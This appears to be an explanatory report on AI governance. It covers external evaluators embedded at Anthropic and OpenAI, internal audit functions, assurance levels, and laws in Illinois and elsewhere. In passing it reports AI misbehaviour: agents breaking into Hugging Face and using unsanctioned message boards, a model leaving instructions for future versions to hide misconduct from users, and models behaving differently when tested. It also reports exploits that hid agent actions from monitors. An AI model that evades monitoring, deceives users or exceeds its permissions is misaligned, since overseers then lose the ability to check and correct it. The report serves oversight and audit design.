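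The clearest reported repairs at OpenAI followed the summer test of its monitoring. According to CNA, OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, and that the findings helped it expand the monitoring system. METR and Redwood had assessed the system only as it stood on or before 21 July, and they had not verified the patches. To do so, they would need OpenAI's permission to access the system again. In November the company agreed to further assessments by METR.

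## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced new agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A month earlier, Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company laptops and access to its internal systems. Both companies call this embedding, and both had promised it in September. OpenAI prefers the term "assessors" to "evaluators". The two companies' terms differ considerably, and critics think OpenAI's fall well short of what its chief executive promised.

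### From the Hugging Face attack to the September pledges

A year earlier, OpenAI had asked fairly little of outsiders. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of a model that confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them. Under this definition, an assessor starts from what the company already believes about its model.

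In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an action the company had not thought to make a claim about. The same month, employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Its title used Jasmine Wang's word for slowing AI development, "pacing".

Amodei wrote his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, after researchers had left Anthropic and spoken about existential threats from AI, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). He called on the industry to develop its models more slowly and, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes, made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan. He wanted them to be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".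 Days later, OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Employees could campaign for outside scrutiny, but only people in Amodei's and Altman's positions could let an evaluator work inside the company. Amodei's and Altman's wording left most of the details open. An ordinary employee can't access every system in the company and usually can't publish anything about it.

The companies also faced outside pressure. Both had signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September, and OpenAI said its November agreements supported its commitments under the Accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI's hand, which goes further than OpenAI's statement. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that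 showed a loss of control. The lawsuit is very unlikely to have prompted the agreements, because OpenAI had said in early October that it was finalising them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that nobody was forcing the company to do this. He was more troubled that OpenAI cited the Accord but not Altman's much stronger promise.

### The case for working inside

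Until recently, companies usually brought in outside testers after training a model, shortly before releasing it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, thinks this is too late. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* explains that testers brought in this late can't catch a model scheming during training or watch how it behaves when the company's own staff use it.

Outside testers may also see a model behave better than it usually would. Earlier research by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models can act differently when they detect a test. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misconduct from users. A tester with only the finished model would have to provoke it into doing something similar, but one with the training records can search for the instructions. OpenAI found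 and published this case itself, which shows that a company's own staff can do such work. Outsiders are more useful for checking whether the staff found everything and reported what they found.

Training records also help an evaluator interpret a good score. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another group that tests models, gave the example of a test of whether a model resists shutdown. A model may pass because it accepts human control or because its developer trained it to do well on that kind of test, and only someone who can see the training data can tell which.

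Many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe that permanent outside observers could have prevented the Hugging Face attack. This is plausible, because OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, so an observer reading the logs would have had weeks to notice the boards. But OpenAI's own employees had as much time and better access, and they did not prevent the attack.

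In proposals published in October, METR asked for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", so that it could work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that this access would include the training code and the company's simulation tools. METR also asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to let evaluators disclose redactions and limits on their access.

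The best evidence so far that embedding works comes from METR and Redwood's summer trial of OpenAI's monitoring system. CNA reports that the researchers found an exploit that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's Codex agents, which write software, to bypass security restrictions and act with all of their user's permissions. The researchers had internal code and documentation, and an outsider with only the public product would probably have struggled to find either problem.

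### Bargaining over publication

Less than a month after the pledges, the companies and the evaluators were arguing about who would control the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded staff would carry trade secrets to their rivals. Proposals included having the company's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

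Either measure would protect secrets but somewhat weaken the evaluation. Employees are less likely to speak frankly when a colleague is watching. Few organisations can do this work, and if each could serve only one developer at a time, nobody would be able to notice the same problem at two companies.

By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible. It told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

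OpenAI's answer leaves it with a great deal of control, because a company that can remove evidence from a text doesn't need the right to approve it. AI companies' existing contract language can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent. Technology companies put similar clauses in most of their contracts. In AI, however, the same fact, such as a detail of a model's architecture, may be both a trade secret and evidence of danger.

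The evaluators had published their minimum conditions in September, in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. They have little means of enforcing these conditions. If they refused to work on worse terms, they would lose access to the models they study, and the company could invite less demanding evaluators.

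### The terms

Anthropic announced its terms on 15 October and sorted evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly dispute. The top tier, which includes only METR, adds employee-like access.

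OpenAI has no tiers and agreed separate terms with each of its four assessors. Those for Apollo and Transluce are the best documented.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developer | Scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests of alignment |
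| Size and length | Six people; no end date reported | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; team size not reported |
| Open to the evaluator | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, including unreleased ones and versions saved during training; relevant code, data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; raw reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; safety case documents |
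| Closed | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; anything withheld for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Anything further that OpenAI declines to provide |
| Contact with employees | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
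| Who approves the evaluator's staff | Not reported | Not reported | OpenAI |
| Payment | None | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether it thinks they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
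| Company must confirm what employees say | Not reported | Yes, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Not reported |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |

Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The team of six also works apart from the rest of METR, and even colleagues with other projects at Anthropic can't see its material. That should reduce leaks, but it also keeps the team from showing its evidence to most of the people at METR who are best qualified to find mistakes in it.

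SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in Anthropic's lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and has already published a pilot review of the previous report. An outside check could be especially useful here after the gap in Anthropic's classifiers, but Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes. The company says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

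In September, Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, became the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its job is to test models adversarially and assess whether they behave as intended. Its access and reporting terms were still unsettled in October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic was also talking to Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked.

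METR plans two assessments at OpenAI. The first covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. METR can question versions of the model saved during the run, read records of its attempts, and see what the company's monitors recorded. It chooses what to look for, but only within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have only a preliminary agreement on the second assessment, which would test the monitoring system again and might let METR check the repairs it couldn't verify after the summer trial.

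Goodfire studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor OpenAI's training runs, help debug them and try to improve the model's alignment. They will publish some of what they learn, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. Helping to repair a model is useful, but it counts as first-line work in the three lines model, and Goodfire would need some distance from that work before auditing the result.

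### An employee mentions a skipped test

Suppose an employee tells an evaluator over lunch that the safety team ran out of computing time and so skipped a test for sabotage before staff began using a new model.

At Anthropic, the METR evaluator can immediately ask which test and model were involved and who made the decision. The employee can answer as they would a colleague who works on alignment risk, unless the answer involves customers, legal advice or the model's architecture. The evaluator can then check whether the company's risk report relies on the test and look for the results in the internal systems. If the results aren't there, the evaluator can ask the person who was supposed to run the test.

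METR could publish that Anthropic skipped the test, since the company can't veto findings about its practices. Anthropic could demand that METR remove a detail that fell into one of the agreed categories. If METR thought the removal was unjustified, it could tell readers so without revealing the detail. The reported terms don't require Anthropic to confirm the employee's account, so METR would have to decide how much proof it wanted.

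An Apollo evaluator at OpenAI must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved for interviews, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The employee would know that OpenAI was about to learn who had raised the subject. Six or seven weeks after the dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, a cautious employee might well end the conversation at that point.

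If the employee is on the approved list, Apollo can ask about the test, because sabotage falls within its four claims. The claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, strong tests do not bring out this behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A skipped test for biological weapons would fall outside all four.

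Apollo would next look for the test in the evaluation results that OpenAI lets it access. OpenAI may withhold records because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because they are embarrassing. If the test were missing, that would support the employee's story but not prove it, since the team might have run the test under another name or stored the results in a system that Apollo can't access.

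To publish what the employee said, Apollo must either establish it independently or get an attestation, the company's formal confirmation of something an evaluator learned informally. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report that it declined and explain how this limits the conclusions. Readers would then learn that OpenAI would not confirm something about its testing, but perhaps not that a test was missing.

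This rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong about what another team did, and a company should have a chance to correct a rumour before it appears in a report. A false attestation would also be more serious for OpenAI than a vague denial. But the rule gives the company a say over testimony against itself, which matters most when the employee's word is the only evidence.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. A missing sabotage test probably falls within that scope. Transluce could ask for the records and, if OpenAI refused, report both the request and the refusal. It could also take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI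 Foundation's board.

If OpenAI kept the model for internal use, however, Transluce could not publish results about it, though the committee would still receive the complete report. The directors might then learn what had gone wrong without the public finding out, roughly as in a conventional internal audit.

### Objections and replies

Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed less than two months earlier, called Altman's September tweet an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He thinks embedded auditing can't achieve its purpose if OpenAI hires the auditors for specific jobs. He is in a dispute with the company, but OpenAI's own partners partly support him. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo wants the same access an employee has, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide. UA.News' *OpenAI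 to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, wrote on X that OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models, Boise State Public Radio reports. That may well be true of each individual assessment, but the access still isn't like an employee's, because an employee who notices something odd in a neighbouring project can usually ask about it. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but have yet to agree on the details.

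Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected to the limits on whom assessors may talk to. She said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and argued that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not yet on the list, and that they have a process for obtaining statements about things they learned informally. This is much less helpful to assessors who don't already know whom to ask for. Anthropic's default works better for them because it lets staff talk to METR unless the subject is off limits.

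Von Arx also complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These could show that a team knew about a bad result before a launch, or that someone argued unsuccessfully for another test, details that formal documents often omit. Boise State Public Radio reports no specific answer from OpenAI. Caution is reasonable because the same channels hold product plans, personal matters and much else unrelated to safety. Still, OpenAI could search the messages for a named model or test and let an assessor read the results, as it did with agent transcripts after the Hugging Face attack.

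Anthropic has been criticised less, but the small size of METR's team there is an obvious weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Another security executive, John Strand, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

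Krell is surely right that six people can't cover the whole company, but they may do quite well on a single question. METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic produced an estimate specific enough for people to argue about. Evaluators can also have AI agents do some of the reading, as the Hugging Face investigators did, but Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

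Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners. Anthropic's answer to doubts about independence is a set of four conditions for evaluators of its most advanced models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists them:

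- enough expertise to recognise when a test has failed, for instance because the model is pretending to be aligned;
- financial and operational independence from the company;
- access that extends to how the company trained the model and how its safeguards work;
- freedom to publish without prior restrictions.

These conditions are sensible, and stricter than those Anthropic applies to everyone it works with. SecureBio, for example, isn't yet free to publish. METR doesn't have all the access that the third condition suggests, because it can't access the architecture.

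### Who pays the evaluators

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". Most of the evaluators are non-profits, and the September pledges left open who would fund them. Experiments in other industries suggest that auditors tend to report differently when someone other than the organisation they check pays them.

METR relies on donations rather than fees from developers. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which makes it unusually secure for an organisation of its kind. But METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have let it use their models for free. It would be odd for a charity to have to pay the companies it investigates, but METR would need a lot of money to replace this free access.

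Transluce has much the same arrangement at OpenAI, receiving free computing but no fee. Apollo had done research with OpenAI before the pilot, which could make it both better informed and more reluctant to offend the company.

The commercial evaluators have more obvious conflicts of interest. Accenture earns part of its income by helping large companies adopt AI, and benefits from good relations with the companies that make it. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are only useful if people can trust their reports, "so independence and transparency are critical". Whether Faculty can be independent and transparent depends partly on contract terms that were not yet settled when he spoke.

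According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be worth more without the sale. The refusal suggests some independence, but a company that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The role that OpenAI's announcement gives Goodfire also consists largely of helping.

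An evaluator that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had admitted a similar worry in their report. A donor can replace a lost fee, but only OpenAI can grant access to its training runs. Paying evaluators from a common fund would solve only part of the problem unless someone other than the developer also chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access.

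### Reports so far

As of late November 2026, none of the teams embedded under the autumn agreements seems to have published findings. METR's list of publications on 23 November contained nothing identified as the work of the six people at Anthropic.

After the six had started, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but it has not said whether any of the six took part. Anthropic could veto the October review, which conflicts with the terms it had announced five days earlier, so METR probably wrote that review under an older agreement. McCandlish has said the assessment of research acceleration was also separate from the embedded work.

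The closest thing to a published result is the summary of the summer trial at OpenAI. METR and Redwood describe that trial as an embedded evaluation, but it ended before Altman made his promise.

METR told Reuters that its report on Anthropic will "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work". Apollo plans one report on what OpenAI's training encourages, and another on the company's tests, internal use of models and ability to detect subversion. Apollo did not say when its four months would begin. Transluce's six weeks start in early December, so its report is unlikely to appear before the middle of January 2027.

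## Internal audit for the board, and laws that require audits

Outside evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. Executives would find it harder to remove an internal audit function, the permanent third line that reports to the board, although its members would still work for the company they check. Researchers have proposed such functions for frontier developers. Illinois law goes further and will require an annual outside audit from 2028.

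### The board's own source of information

Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that company directors have a duty to oversee risk, but most of them work part-time and rely for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. An internal audit team gives the directors a second source. If the chief risk officer reports that a model is safe to release, the chief audit executive can tell the board how far to trust that report and point out any flaws in the method behind it.

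Schuett's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when directors removed Altman, who they reportedly felt had withheld information from them. Many of the facts were not public, so Schuett doesn't claim that auditors would have prevented the crisis. But the case shows how much a board's decisions can depend on what it knows. Developers' safety frameworks have since given boards more decisions to make.

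Much of an internal auditor's work would concern the company's own evaluations. Schuett gives four reasons why these may mislead, and suggests something for auditors to do about each:

- Staff may never test for a dangerous ability. Auditors could examine how they choose their tests and find out what other developers run.
- A laboratory result may say little about ordinary use. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, to see how well the tests generalise.
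- The people who build a model often test it as well, and they want to release it. Auditors could sit in on the meetings where they interpret the results, and challenge them.
- A model may behave well only because it has recognised a test. Auditors with enough technical skill could check for this themselves.

Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the main frameworks committed developers to pause if their safeguards were inadequate. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved had a strong reason to decide that the safeguards were adequate. Reading the final memo would not reveal whether this had influenced the decision, so he wants auditors to attend meetings and interview staff.

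Third, he suggests that the function could serve as a contact for employees who fear that a manager is about to release something dangerous. The auditors don't answer to that manager, and because they work for the company, the employee can discuss confidential details with them. This could help in the many situations that whistleblower law doesn't cover.

Schuett cites studies from other industries that link internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These studies mostly report associations, which may exist because well-run companies are more likely to pay for good auditors.

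No frontier developer is publicly known to have an internal audit function that covers catastrophic risk. Schuett found no sign of one, and no developer seems to have announced one since. Anthropic has a research team whose job is to show how the company's alignment methods could fail, but nothing public suggests that it reports to the board. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so Anthropic may set up a more conventional audit team when it goes public, though such teams have traditionally focused on finance.

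### Scope, staff and access

A company setting up an internal audit function would have to decide what it should check. Gomez and colleagues divide the work into three layers. An audit of a model might test whether its classifiers still block dangerous answers when someone tries hard to get past them. This examines the source of the danger directly, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a launch and soon goes out of date. An audit of the surrounding systems covers areas such as access controls, activity logs and incident response. Ordinary IT auditors can do much of this, and their findings stay current for longer, but the board can't learn from them how dangerous the model is.

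Governance audits examine who made a decision and what they knew. They are the cheapest kind of audit and stay valid longest, but they can miss technical problems. In 2017, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and procedures for handling incidents, but attackers exploited a known software flaw that it had not fixed. A governance audit that checked only the documents could have given Equifax a good report.

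Auditors in most industries review high-risk areas about once a year. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so they could release three more models before anyone revisits an annual audit's findings. Gomez and colleagues think annual audits suit governance and the more stable systems. For faster-moving risks, they suggest extra audits after serious incidents, quick reviews lasting six to eight weeks, and software that checks logs continuously. They also suggest that the board review the audit plan during the year. But every extra audit takes up safety staff's time, and Schuett warns that boards can tire of receiving too many separate assurances.

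The choice between employees and an outside firm for internal audit involves a trade-off between secrecy and credibility. Employees can examine sensitive material without taking it outside the company, and they learn how its teams really work, but outsiders may object that the company is auditing itself. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it needs access to the company's secrets, may know less about AI than the people it audits, and may be hoping to sell them consulting.

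Gomez and colleagues favour a mix of in-house and outsourced staff. An employee serves as chief audit executive and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The British bank Monzo started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, moved to a mixed one, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. A developer could recruit some auditors from its own safety teams, but they would need a cooling-off period before auditing anything they had helped to build.

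The chief audit executive would report to the board or one of its committees, which at OpenAI would probably be the Safety and Security Committee.

Internal auditors normally have unrestricted access to records, which is awkward when those records include model weights that a foreign government might want to steal. Gomez and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Organisation charts and policies show what the company intends, and written procedures show how it plans to do it. Interviews and incident records show what people do in practice, and technical records show what the models and computers did.

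Without the last two, auditors can say only that a safeguard is well designed, not that it works. Gomez and colleagues suggest letting auditors see the most sensitive material in a secure room or during monitored, time-limited sessions. If even that is impossible, auditors should tell the board they can offer only limited assurance.

### An illustrative audit of release decisions

Suppose a developer made 80 release decisions in a year, including public launches, significant updates and decisions to let employees use a new model. The board asks the chief audit executive whether the company tested each model properly before releasing it.

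The auditors first need a complete list of releases. The safety team's list would omit any release that bypassed the team, so the auditors make their own from the records of the computers that run the models, which include every version that anyone used. In this case the two lists match.

They then draw 25 releases at random, because managers asked to supply examples would probably pick the best-documented launches. For each release they ask:

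1. Did staff run every test that the safety framework requires?
2. Did they test the version that the company released, with the same safeguards switched on?
3. Had somebody written down the passing score before the results came in?
4. Did the tests finish before the release?
5. Did the person who approved the release see the full results?

The auditors trace each answer to an original record, such as a dated test log with the model version's identifying code. They don't accept summaries written afterwards. They also repeat two of the tests to see whether they get similar results.

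Of the 25 releases, 22 pass on every question, and the other three are exceptions.

| What the auditors found | Managers' explanation | Agreed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Employees began using a model four days before its sabotage test finished | The team was short of computing time | Release software will reject any model without a finished test |
| Staff had tested an earlier version of an updated model | Engineers thought the change was too small to matter | A written rule on which changes require new tests |
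| An executive approved a launch without knowing that the model had failed a test | The summary left out the failure | The approver must open and sign the full results |

Three exceptions in a sample of 25 suggest about ten among all 80 releases, but the sample is so small that the true number could be from 3 to 22, at a 95% confidence level. If the auditors had found no exceptions, they still could not have ruled out as many as seven among the 80.

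The board's report gives the count and this range, and explains which exceptions matter most. The third is probably the worst, because the test worked and the company ignored the result without anyone deciding to. The report names a manager and a deadline for each remedy. Managers can correct factual mistakes before the board sees the report, but they can't remove an exception. The chief audit executive discusses the report with the directors without other executives in the room.

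Three months later the auditors check the remedies. They try to release a harmless dummy model that has no test record, and the software blocks it. They also sample 12 of the releases made since the first audit and find one in which staff had again tested the wrong version. They tell the board that the second remedy, the written rule, has failed, although the company issued it as promised.

This audit shows whether the company followed its own rules. It provides little evidence of whether the tests were good enough to detect a dangerous ability, which specialists would need much longer to judge. In a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, an audit of the evaluations for cyberattack abilities alone takes 100 days.

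### Capture, weak skills and false comfort

Schuett admits that executives often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that every internal audit team constantly struggles to stay independent. He therefore thinks developers also need outside auditors. Cooling-off periods and visiting specialists would help too. None of these measures protects the auditors if the board is weak. An internal audit team that reported to the OpenAI directors behind Altman's removal would soon have lost the people meant to act on its report.

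Few candidates also understand both internal audit and frontier AI, and there is no settled method for auditing a frontier developer. Schuett suggests hiring experienced auditors and teaching them about AI, hiring AI governance specialists and teaching them to audit, and giving both groups AI tools. The shortage of skills is less serious because much of the work resembles the illustration above, where a careful auditor with no machine learning background can notice that a test finished four days late. But judging whether the test was hard enough takes technical expertise, and a team without it could approve a well-documented but useless evaluation.

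Executives would probably complain about delay. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would still have found flaws, perhaps delaying the release by more weeks or months. He argues that caution can also benefit the company. For example, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after Google's Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But this example gives his argument limited support, because an audit of catastrophic risk would probably not have caught that kind of error.

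The hardest objection to answer is that internal audit can give false comfort. Schuett tells developers that an internal audit function would make them look responsible, and that the first to set one up would get most of the good publicity. In a footnote, he acknowledges Power's worry that being seen to be audited may matter more to an organisation than the audit itself. Meyer and Rowan would predict something similar.

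Gomez and colleagues propose that auditors say plainly how much they were able to check. That would help a careful director, although a busy one may remember only that the company passed. Standard terms for each level of checking would also help.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose such a vocabulary for outside audits. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them at the lowest level, and assume it may be trying to deceive them at the highest.

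| Level | Length and rough cost | What auditors can see | What they could miss | Feasible when (forecast of January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, tested mainly from outside in several versions; a few internal documents and interviews | Abilities that take skill to bring out; gaps between paperwork and practice; anything the company hides | Already |
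| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' internals; training and testing records; decision records; staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, relevant internal messages and any process the auditors choose, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
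| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything, including the hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

At the first level, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and can confirm that staff followed the release rules for a particular model. At the third, auditors watch major training runs as they happen, and someone other than the developer must pay them. The fourth level borrows from arms control and could support an agreement between the United States and China in which each side would expect the other to cheat.

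Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They call the cost figures very uncertain. Several of them work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would probably do some of these audits, so they have a stake in the market and also know it unusually well.

By these descriptions, Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI looks closest to the first level. METR spent 11 weeks examining research acceleration at Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. That work came closer to the second level but covered only one question. Audits at either level are not very good at detecting fraud, which would be a serious limitation if a developer set out to mislead its auditors. Brundage and colleagues say they are better at finding mistakes.

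### What Illinois will require

Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws. The audit duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

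From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The auditor must understand the safety of frontier models and follow generally accepted auditing standards. It must report whether the company has substantially complied, explain each failure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the company must publish a redacted copy of the report with a summary, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

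Lawyers disagree about how much the audit covers. Levi and colleagues say that it covers the developer's duties under the Act and the company's internal controls for meeting them. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as covering only the section on safety frameworks. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not have to check whether the company met the Act's requirement to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours.

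Either way, the auditor will measure the company largely against a framework the company wrote. The Act lists the topics a framework must address, including capability thresholds and the security of unreleased models, and requires the developer to publish and justify any material change. But a company could pass by setting itself modest rules and following them. The Act's reference to accepted auditing standards also leaves much undefined, because the field has hardly any such standards. A loosely written standard has already weakened New York City's audits of hiring tools.

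The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A million dollars is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company required to have an audit, and about what Brundage and colleagues expect a second-level audit to cost. The fine alone therefore gives a developer little reason to pay for a thorough audit. The developer might worry more about a published report that lists its failures, because customers and investors can read it.

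### Europe, New York, California and Washington

The European Union requires less outside auditing but can impose much larger fines. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code's eighth safety commitment, as Gomez and colleagues explain, a company must make someone responsible for assessing whether it handles systemic risk adequately, and must report the results to its board or an equivalent body. The company can decide who does this and how, so an internal audit function would be an obvious way to comply but isn't required. The Code separately calls for independent outside evaluators to test the riskiest models, with exceptions.

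New York's RAISE Act closely resembles the Illinois law. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), neither the RAISE Act nor California's SB 53 requires an annual independent audit. Both laws rely on companies to publish their frameworks and report incidents, which helps officials learn what a company says it does.

| Rule | Companies covered | Subject of the check | Who checks | Start | Penalty |
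|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Whether the company's handling of systemic risk is adequate | People the company assigns, inside or outside | AI Act duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | None under the Code; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the Act |
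| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Compliance with the framework section, and perhaps the whole Act | An independent third party that the company hires | January 2028 for audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| New York RAISE Act | As in Illinois, but only for models that cost more than $100 million in computing | No annual audit; published framework and incident reports | State officials | January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
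| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator | Signed in September 2026 | None |

In September 2026 California adopted two further bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, that deal with auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for the state to approve private organisations that would certify AI developers. Certification was voluntary, and early drafts gave certified developers some protection against lawsuits over harm. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state, restricted their financial ties to the companies they audit, and given the public a way to report misconduct. Legislators had well over a year to amend both bills, so the adopted versions may differ. Neither early version required frontier developers to hire an auditor,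 but rules of this kind could make audits under other laws more trustworthy.

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers more kinds of checking than any of these laws, but nobody can enforce it. Mascellino (2026) reported the signing in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that both the team and the outsider report to.

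The internal team and the board committee together come close to what Schuett proposed. However, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the internal team both checks the controls and fixes the problems it finds. This is troubling because a team that repairs a control and then reports on it is judging its own work, though a company could keep the two jobs separate.

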